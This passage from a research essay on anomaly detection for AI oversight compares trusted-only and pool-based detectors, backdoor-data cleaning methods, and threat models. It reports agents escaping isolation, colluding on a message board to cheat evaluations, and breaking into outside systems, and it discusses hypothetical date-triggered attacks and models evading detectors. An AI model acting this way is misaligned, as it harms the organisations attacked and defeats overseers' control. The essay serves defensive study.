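| 10 | 1.9 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3.66 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 4.81 | 1 | 0.50 |

When ε is 0.02, the scores rank inputs in the same order as with a clean trusted set, so a perfect estimate of the ratio gives the same AUROC. When ε is 0.2, the order reverses, so the most anomalous inputs get the lowest scores and an AUROC of 0.94 would become 0.06.

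Theory on mutually contaminated samples gives the same condition. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) studies two classes, each contaminated by some examples of the other, and proves that the contaminated likelihood ratio ranks examples in the same order as the true one if the two contamination rates add up to less than 1. Here the trusted set represents the normal class, with contamination ε, and the pool represents the anomalous class, with contamination 1 − π, so the rates add up to less than 1 exactly when ε is less than π.

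The user cannot tell from the data alone whether the trusted set has a smaller share of anomalies than the untrusted pool, and has to know this from some other source. A trusted set with 2% anomalies and a pool with 10% have the same distributions as a trusted set with 98% and a pool with 90% if the normal and anomalous distributions are swapped.

If the user does know this, and neither distribution contains a share of the other, the extremes of the density ratio determine both rates. The lowest is (1 − π)/(1 − ε) and the highest is π/ε. In the example with ε at 0.02, these are 0.918 and 5, and solving the two equations gives π = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues note that Menon and colleagues studied this kind of estimate in 2015. In the example with ε at 0.2, a user who wrongly assumed that the trusted set was cleaner would estimate ε at 0.8. The user could recognize from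 such an implausible figure that the ranking is reversed.

### What preserving the ranking leaves out

Even when ε is below π, contamination makes anomalies stand out less. The ratio cannot exceed π/ε, which is 5 when π is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, so benign shift can more easily outscore anomalies. A harmless topic that is five times as common in normal deployment data as in normal trusted data would score 4.6. An anomaly would need a likelihood ratio of 441 to match it, compared with 36 if the trusted set were clean. If the topic were six times as common, no anomaly outside that topic could match it, however high its likelihood ratio.

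Contamination also means the builders need more data. Suppose a detector catches a share *T* of anomalies and has a false positive rate of *F*. The share of inputs it flags is then higher in the pool than in the trusted set by (π − ε)(*T* − *F*), where π and ε are the shares of anomalies in the pool and the trusted set. When π is 10%, contamination of 2% reduces this difference by a fifth, so the builders need about 1.6 times as many inputs to measure it with the same relative precision. If inspection had left ε at 9.5%, they would need about 400 times as many.

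These formulas describe an ideal classifier, and other methods may fail sooner. The quantum entropy score behaves similarly in the earlier example with 100 measurements, where π is 10%. The pool's whitened variance in the direction of the anomalies is 1.9 with a clean trusted set, about 1.6 with 2% contamination, and 0.8 with 20%. At 20%, the score gives that direction less weight than the others.

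Correlation clustering could fail even when ε is far below π, because its score depends on only the ten nearest trusted inputs. If ten of 2,500 trusted images (0.4%) carry the trigger, they may land in the middle of the backdoored group and give all its members low scores. Keenan and colleagues tested contamination only for the three trusted-only scores, so it is unknown whether this happens.

### Rare anomalies and imperfect vetting

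The condition that ε be less than π is easy to meet when anomalies are common but hard to verify when they are rare. If π is 0.1%, the trusted set must have fewer than one anomaly per 1,000 inputs, so one anomaly in a trusted set of 313 (0.3%) is too many. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.1%, a user would have to thoroughly investigate about 3,000 randomly chosen trusted inputs and find no anomalies.

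If reviewers build the trusted set by vetting a sample of the same traffic that fills the pool, ε will be below π as long as they reject anomalies more often than normal inputs. A reversal is more likely when the trusted set comes from a different source. For example, an attacker might poison 1% of a public dataset that the company uses as its reference, then send the trigger in only one of every 10,000 deployment inputs.

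When reviewers vet the same traffic, the anomalies they accept are not a random sample of all anomalies, although the formulas above assume they are. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues also exclude errors that depend on an example's features. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that reviewers accept an input with measurements *x*. The trusted density is then proportional to *h*ᵤ(*x*)*a*(*x*), so the ratio of pool density to trusted density is proportional to 1/*a*(*x*). The classifier can therefore learn only which measurements reviewers tend to reject.

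A trusted set that contains anomalies can still be useful. Suppose half of Bob's answers are right, and reviewers accept those and reject the wrong ones. If the model's activations are similar whether Bob is right or wrong, reviewers accept half of the inputs with Bob-like activations and all of those with Alice-like ones. Bob's inputs, including those he answers correctly, get twice the score of Alice's. But if the activations also reveal whether the answer is right, the classifier can separate Bob's wrong answers from the rest, and his right answers score the same as Alice's. An anomaly that reviewers never catch in any form does not affect the ratio.

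### Sifting out a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues developed Meta-Sift to find a small clean subset of a poisoned dataset. It relies on the idea that a model trained on clean data will predict poisoned examples badly. Ideally, it would find the split of the data for which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so the method approximates it:

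1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. Make a second pass, training the classifier together with a small network that turns each example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier learns more from examples with high weights, while the small network learns to give low weights to examples that the classifier predicts badly.
3. Repeat the first two steps to get five such pairs of networks.
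4. Alter each example at random, for instance by cropping or blurring it, and average the weights that the five pairs give it.
5. Keep the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

With 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. It also selected no poisoned images under the successful attacks that Zeng and colleagues tested on three other image datasets. Five existing automatic filters were inconsistent, and on some attacks each selected more poisoned images than random choice would have. The sifted set also worked for other defences. With it, the backdoor-removal method that had failed with 8 poisoned examples reduced the attack's success rate to 11%. The rate was 13% with a set known to be clean and 97% with a random selection from the poisoned data.

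Meta-Sift needs only a small clean subset, so it can discard most of the data. Across the attacks, it could reliably select a clean subset of about 5% of the dataset. That may be enough to fit a detector but not to certify a very low false positive rate. The selected examples also tend to be the easiest to predict, so the subset may be narrower than normal deployment data and introduce benign shift.

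Meta-Sift assumes that most examples in each class are clean. It selected a clean set when 40% of the images were poisoned, but at 50% its selections contained 24% to 63% as many poisoned images as a random selection. It also assumes that poisoned examples are hard to predict from clean ones, which is doubtful for anomalies that passed vetting because their outputs were correct. A model trained only on Alice's answers would easily predict Bob's correct answers, so their loss would be low and Meta-Sift would be unlikely to remove them.

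### Refining by repeated filtering

Yoon and colleagues' method, SRR, removes suspicious inputs and keeps most of the rest. It divides the data into several parts, usually five, and fits a simple one-class detector, such as a Gaussian, to each. Each detector then scores the whole dataset and flags a fixed percentage of the inputs. SRR keeps only the inputs that no detector flags and uses them to train the network that produces the features. It repeats this process as the features improve, then fits the final detector to the remaining data.

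On CIFAR-10 with 10% contamination, SRR raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.899, compared with 0.921 for a clean training set. With 6% contamination, the original detector scored 0.855. Averaging several detectors without removing any data gave 0.862, refining the data for only the final detector gave 0.885, and the full method gave 0.910. It therefore helped to clean the data used to learn the features, not only the data used to fit the detector.

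When 4% of the training data was anomalous, SRR removed about 80% of the anomalies and just under 20% of the normal inputs, which would reduce contamination to about 1%. The normal inputs it removed are probably the unusual ones, so a threshold based on the filtered data would be too low. A user could fit the detector to the filtered data but would need other data to set the threshold.

SRR needs an estimate of the contamination rate to determine how much of the data to flag. Yoon and colleagues recommend flagging between one and two times that rate. When the rate is unknown, they split the scores into two groups at the cutoff that minimizes the variation within each group. This gave an AUROC of 0.906 on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.910 obtained with the true rate.

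The method also assumes that anomalies are rare and that a detector fitted on contaminated data will score them as unusual. The anomalies in the CIFAR-10 tests were varied because they came from nine classes. Many copies of one backdoor trigger might be harder to remove, because each part of the data would contain some of them and every detector could learn to accept them. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2023) reports that refining contaminated data often worked better than training on normal data alone, but its tests used readings from machines, where nobody was trying to hide the anomalies.

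### Spending a small labelling budget

If people can recognise an anomaly when they investigate it closely, a user can have them check the most suspicious trusted inputs. Label-Trim, a method by Bashari and colleagues, has people label the 50 calibration inputs with the highest anomaly scores and removes only the confirmed anomalies. The researchers compared it with other ways of treating the calibration set, averaging results over the six image datasets with a target false positive rate of 1%.

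| Treatment of the calibration set | False positive rate, ε = 1% | False positive rate, ε = 5% | Anomalies caught, ε = 5%, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove the highest-scoring share ε without checking | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest-scoring inputs | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Label 50 random inputs and keep only the normal ones | 0% | 0% | 0 |
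| Remove every anomaly (ideal) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Fifty labels recovered all the lost detections at 1% contamination and about 80% of them at 5%. Removing high-scoring inputs without checking them caught the most anomalies, but only because it also discarded unusual normal inputs, which lowered the threshold too far. A clean set of at most 50 random inputs was useless at this target because its lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

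Label-Trim's approximate guarantee requires the number of labels to be at most *α*(*n* + 1), where *α* is the target false-positive rate and *n* is the size of the calibration set. With 50 labels and a target of 1%, it needs at least 4,999 calibration inputs. The method also depends on the detector to rank anomalies near the top. Bashari and colleagues contaminated the detector's training data at the same rate as the calibration set, and as the rate rose, the detector became worse at choosing inputs to label.

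For mechanistic anomalies, getting correct labels may be the hard part. The reviewers who accepted these inputs would need a better test than the one they used the first time, such as physically checking the vault instead of watching the footage again. With a budget of only 50 labels, they can use a test that takes much more effort per input, but if no better test exists, they will repeat their earlier mistakes.

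### When anomalies fill the trusted set

All these remedies need either enough normal inputs for anomalies to look unusual or someone who can recognise an anomaly. If an AI has tampered with the cameras in every trusted recording, there are no normal recordings to compare against. SRR would then remove the least typical cases of tampering, and Meta-Sift would select the cases that are easiest to predict. If a few recordings were untampered, either method might discard them as outliers.

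Adding a pool of unlabeled untrusted data would not help. If the AI tampers in deployment as well, the trusted set and the pool have the same distribution, so their density ratio is 1 everywhere. If it sometimes behaves honestly in deployment, the detector flags the honest inputs because they look new. Reviewers with a reliable test could discover the problem by labelling a few recordings, but they would have no trusted set left after removing the anomalies.

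## Which setting fits which threat?

An unlabeled pool can help only if it contains anomalies before someone must act on the detector's scores. The benefit then depends on how common the anomalies are and whether they resemble one another. The choice of setting also depends on whether a company could undo the harm from a missed anomaly and who can influence what data goes into the pool.

| Threat | Anomalies available before the decision | Anomaly share | Are they alike? | Can the company undo the harm? | Who shapes the pool? | Setting that fits |
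|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First catastrophic act by a model that behaved well until then | none | zero until the act | nothing to compare | no | the model and its users | trusted-only |
| Repeated low-cost failures | earlier failures in the logs | varies | often | mostly | the model and its users | trusted-only at first, then both |
| Tampering during training | episodes awaiting a training update | may grow if tampering earns reward | often | yes, if the model reached no outside systems | the model | unlabeled-untrusted, batch by batch |
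| Poisoned dataset | the whole dataset | equal to the poisoning rate | usually, within one attack | yes, before training | the attacker | unlabeled-untrusted |
| Misuse by many users | past requests | usually low | if users share a technique | sometimes | users | trusted-only for live requests, both for logs |

An adversary can influence the unlabeled pool or the internal signals that a detector measures, so a company should not assume that either setting withstands a deliberate attack.

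### The first act

If a model behaves well until it does something catastrophic, the logs from before that act contain no anomalies, so the detector has to recognise the act from trusted data alone.

Xu and Filan discussed an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks people from then on. Its developers train it up to day 40 and deploy it until day 60. Filan doubted that the attack would count as an anomaly, because the AI follows the same plan every day. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer holds, so a detector could raise an alarm without any information about what the AI is about to do. The developers could learn nothing about the attack from logs of days 41 to 49, because the check gives its usual result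 on all of them.

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels similarly argue that if an AI attempts a takeover, part of the explanation for its output would be that it now believes it can succeed, which it never believed in training. They call the related backdoor problem high-stakes because the aim is to avoid even a single failure in deployment.

A detector is still needed after a long clean record. Xu assumes a set of samples in which the AI never does anything catastrophic, and reasons that if there are a million of them, the rate of catastrophic acts is unlikely to be much above one in a million. If the true rate were one in a million, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophic act in the first million samples and a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the next million.

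In ARC's post, Christiano proposes a cautious detector that allows for some bad behaviour in the trusted set. The user sets an upper limit on the share of trusted cases that bad mechanisms could explain. Any set of mechanisms that explains the rest might be the complete set of good ones, so the detector flags an input if at least one such set fails to explain it.

Suppose ten mechanisms each explain 10% of the cases where the diamond appears safe. If the limit is 5%, none of the ten can be bad, so the detector accepts inputs that rely on any of them. If the limit is 10%, any one of them could be camera tampering, so the detector flags every input that relies on only one of them. Catching the first act this way requires a very clean trusted set or a high tolerance for false alarms.

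The response to an alarm also matters. Christiano suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the input that caused the alarm. He acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people cannot supervise the model properly on the flagged inputs.

The first-act argument shows that past logs can't help, but it doesn't show that trusted data will be enough. Even the best trusted-only detectors misranked many inputs in the quirky-model experiments. Johnston and colleagues conclude that mechanistic anomaly detection may work in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

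### Behaviour that the model has never practised

Backdoor tests are weak evidence about whether a detector would catch a model's first attack. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels object that experimenters train the bad behaviour into the model in these tests, whereas a scheming model would not have shown it before. Backdoor training rewards a model for treating triggered inputs differently, which may leave an internal pattern that all those inputs share. A model attacking for the first time might instead rely on planning skills that it also uses for ordinary tasks.

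If so, backdoor tests could make both settings look better than they are. Outside those tests, a trusted-only detector would have a less distinctive pattern to find, and a pool-based detector would not have the many similar examples the tests provide.

Christiano hopes that a detector could still tell the two kinds of behaviour apart, even if they involve the same parts of the model. His example is a video-prediction model that wants to maximise paperclips. In training, it consistently decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos. In deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion, so its answers vary with its strategy. A backdoor test can't show whether a detector would pick up this difference.

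Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels suggest two alternatives that may be closer to the real problem: adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and correlations that hold in training but break later. The model isn't trained to fail in either case. Experimenters could also compare the two settings on these tests by fitting one detector on trusted data alone and another with similar failures in its unlabeled pool.

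### Waiting for failures to recur

The case for using a pool of untrusted data is strongest when failures recur and the company keeps logs. Flattery is one example of a recurring failure. Models may learn to flatter their supervisors because flattery affects the supervisors' judgement without their noticing. One flattering answer does little harm, and the model will probably give many more.

Johnston and colleagues associate the setting that has unlabeled untrusted data as well with developers who are content to improve gradually. These developers collect anomalies as they arise and improve the detector, so that anomalous behaviour becomes less frequent. They associate the trusted-only setting with the harder problem of catching the behaviour the first time. Christiano's proposal to retrain after an alarm also relies on learning from failures, although a detector must catch the first one.

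On average, a pool needs *k*/π inputs to contain *k* anomalies. If every anomaly does harm, the company suffers *k* failures before it can fit the detector, plus any that occur during fitting.

The earlier example with 100 measurements shows roughly how large *k* must be. Every anomaly in it had the same shift of 3 standard deviations. The quantum entropy score starts to detect the direction of this shift when the anomalies' excess variance, 9π, exceeds √(100/*n*), where *n* is the size of the pool. This requires about 1.23/π² inputs, of which about 1.23/π are anomalies.

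| Anomaly share π | Inputs needed | Failures endured | Time at 10,000 inputs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 123 | 12 | 44 seconds |
| 1% | 12,300 | 123 | 1.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 1.23 million | 1,235 | 5 days |
| 0.01% | 123 million | 12,346 | 17 months |

If failures become ten times rarer, the company has to wait 100 times as long and endure ten times as many failures. The wait scales in the same way as the error bound of Blanchard and colleagues. These figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the builders knew the trusted covariance exactly, and they mark only the point where detection becomes possible.

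If the anomalies had a larger shift of 6 standard deviations, the wait would be much shorter because the pool would need only one-sixteenth as many inputs and anomalies. But Mahalanobis distance fitted on trusted data alone would then have an AUROC of about 0.94, so the pool could improve detection less.

Confirming which past inputs were anomalies can help much more than collecting more unlabeled inputs. In the example, the average of 12 confirmed anomalies would point close enough to the true direction for a linear detector to reach an AUROC of about 0.94, regardless of π. This is supervised learning, though, and the detector may still miss other kinds of anomaly.

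The company can run a trusted-only detector while the pool fills. If π is 1% and this detector stops half of the anomalies, about 62 of the 123 take effect, and all 123 still enter the log. Those 62 failures would have occurred even if the company weren't collecting a pool, but a company might deploy a model too early because it expects to have a better detector later. Early deployment might be acceptable if the failures are flattering answers, but not if they are wrong drug doses.

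### Holding a batch before release

A company can avoid this wait if its model's outputs don't have to take effect immediately. It can hold a batch of outputs, fit a detector on the trusted set and the batch, and release only the outputs that the detector doesn't flag. The detector can then learn from the first anomalies before they do any harm, even though the first-act argument rules out learning about them from earlier logs.

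The batch must still contain enough similar anomalies. When π is 1% in the example, the company would hold 12,300 outputs for up to 1.2 hours. Even if the detector caught all 123 anomalies, a false positive rate of 1% would add about 122 false alarms, so about half of the alarms would be false. When π is 0.1%, the first outputs in the batch would wait five days.

Comparing outputs within a batch does not help if only one is anomalous. But holding the batch gives the company time to use slower methods that need only trusted data. Functional attribution, for example, is too slow for a live conversation with a language model but might be acceptable for work that can wait overnight. People could also investigate the outputs with the highest scores before anything takes effect. This extra time may be the main benefit of holding the batch when the threat is a single catastrophic act.

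If there is no benign shift, AdaDetect suits this arrangement because its limit on false discoveries applies to the batch the company is about to release.

Agents are harder to monitor this way because they often need the result of one step before taking the next. A company could let routine steps proceed and hold only those with serious consequences, such as sending data outside the company or changing software that other systems use. It could also screen plans before the AI carries them out. Christiano suggests choosing only plans under which the diamond appears safe and the reason it appears safe is not plausibly abnormal. If another good plan is available, a false alarm then means only that one plan is rejected.

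### Tampering during training

Reinforcement learning usually works in batches already. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to update the model's weights. The developer can hold back suspicious attempts before the update so that the model does not learn from them. Johnston and colleagues propose using detectors to find anomalous training signals, which developers can then investigate or discard.

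Tampering that earns a high reward tends to become more common, which gives a pool-based detector more examples. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly tried to cheat, for instance by searching for hidden files or evaluation code. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

False alarms do relatively little harm if the developer simply discards flagged episodes. Suppose a model tampers in 10% of episodes, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. The developer would discard 13.5% of all episodes, a third of them honest. Tampering would fall to about 1.2% of the remaining episodes.

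However, training would still reward tampering that the detector missed. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels list as an open question whether training with a detector teaches a model not to tamper or only to evade detection. The developer could look for undetected tampering by having people investigate a random sample of the episodes the detector accepts.

Discarding an episode also can't undo anything the model did outside its test environment. If an agent has already broken into another organisation's computer, holding back the training update only prevents the model from learning from the break-in. The developer would also need a detector that can stop individual actions.

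### Screening a poisoned dataset

Someone screening a dataset before training has all of it available and can take as long as necessary. The unlabeled pool is the dataset, so the share of anomalies equals the poisoning rate. The attacker chooses that rate but needs enough poisoned examples to teach the model the backdoor. Those examples usually share a trigger, which makes them easier to detect as a group.

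How the user divides the data can matter as much as how many poisoned examples it contains. In the SPECTRE test, 250 poisoned images were labeled "deer" and made up only 0.5% of the training data but nearly 5% of the images with that label. In the example with 100 measurements, the score would start to detect similar anomalies in the full dataset of 50,250 images once there were about 249 of them. Among the 5,250 images labeled "deer", about 81 would be enough.

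Removing a clean example does little harm, so the user can choose a low threshold. The main danger is that the trusted set comes from the same poisoned source as the untrusted pool, because the pool helps only if it has a higher share of anomalies than the trusted set. After training, a trusted-only detector can provide a second check by screening for triggered inputs in deployment, even if only one arrives.

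### Misuse by many users

Misuse often involves jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. If a jailbreak spreads among users, a company's logs may contain many similar examples. The company still has to decide immediately whether to answer each request, so it needs a live detector as well as one that reviews the logs.

Johnston and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues (2022) that used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels mention an experiment on detecting jailbreaks as one of the few tests of mechanistic anomaly detection. But a harmful request may not produce a mechanistic anomaly. If a model answers a dangerous chemistry question in the same way as a harmless one, its internal activity may look normal. Companies also have examples of many kinds of misuse and can train an ordinary classifier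 on them.

Pools are less useful against rare jailbreaks. If one request in 10,000 uses a particular jailbreak, the company in the earlier example would have to wait 17 months, and by then its users may have moved on to another technique.

The company could shorten the wait by fitting the pool-based detector only on requests that a trusted-only detector flags. Suppose the trusted-only detector flags 1% of normal requests and 30% of jailbreaks. The jailbreak's share of the flagged requests would be about 0.3%. If the same formula applied to them, the pool would need about 138,000 flagged requests, which would take about eight weeks to collect. For a fair comparison, the company would also need trusted requests that the same detector flags, and a trusted set of a million would supply only about 10,000.

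New features and new groups of users also cause benign shifts, which a detector that uses the pool may mistake for misuse.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026).

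This threat is very different from a lone first act. The 700 agents were 58% of those on the message board, though they would have been a smaller share of all OpenAI's agents. In a pool where most inputs are anomalous, a method that treats the majority as normal would fail, so a trusted set would be essential. The agents also influenced one another through their messages, so they provide less evidence than 700 independent examples would.

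The earlier example suggests that the choice of pool could matter a lot at this scale. If 700 of 1,200 held outputs had the same shift, their excess variance would be about 18 times the level at which quantum entropy starts to detect it. Adding 100,000 older, normal outputs to the pool would reduce the excess to about twice that level. A company should therefore examine recent batches both separately and together with its older logs.

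There were also earlier warnings. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July did not know how significant it was. A better detector would have helped only if its alarms had reached people ready to act on them.

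The other incident involved a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on the site while researching public medical spending. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and reports that a model reached four Australian government systems that month. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident, and notified the government on 10 September.

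In the Medicare case, logs let OpenAI find the access about eight weeks later, too late to prevent it. If similar failures had happened once a week, about eight more would have occurred before OpenAI discovered the first.

Reviewing logs also takes a lot of work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its wider review to take several months and had notified dozens of organisations. Most of the activity reviewed so far involved routine research tasks. A detector from either setting could rank the logs so that people investigate the most suspicious activity first.

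OpenAI describes a different way to use past failures. Its monitors read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but they were not running on the evaluations involved in the July incident. OpenAI then used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise the types of behaviour involved. This is closer to learning from confirmed anomalies than to fitting a detector on an unlabeled pool.

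OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If these monitors include improvements OpenAI made with hindsight, the estimate may overstate how well they would perform on a new kind of incident.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A rule like this is practical only if false alarms are rare. At 10,000 inputs per hour, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms an hour. If each took half an hour to investigate, the company would need 50 people working at all times. A rate of one in a million would produce about one false alarm every four days.

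OpenAI also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. A monitor trained on the July attack could miss the first attack of an entirely different kind, so the company would still need a detector that needs no examples of similar failures.
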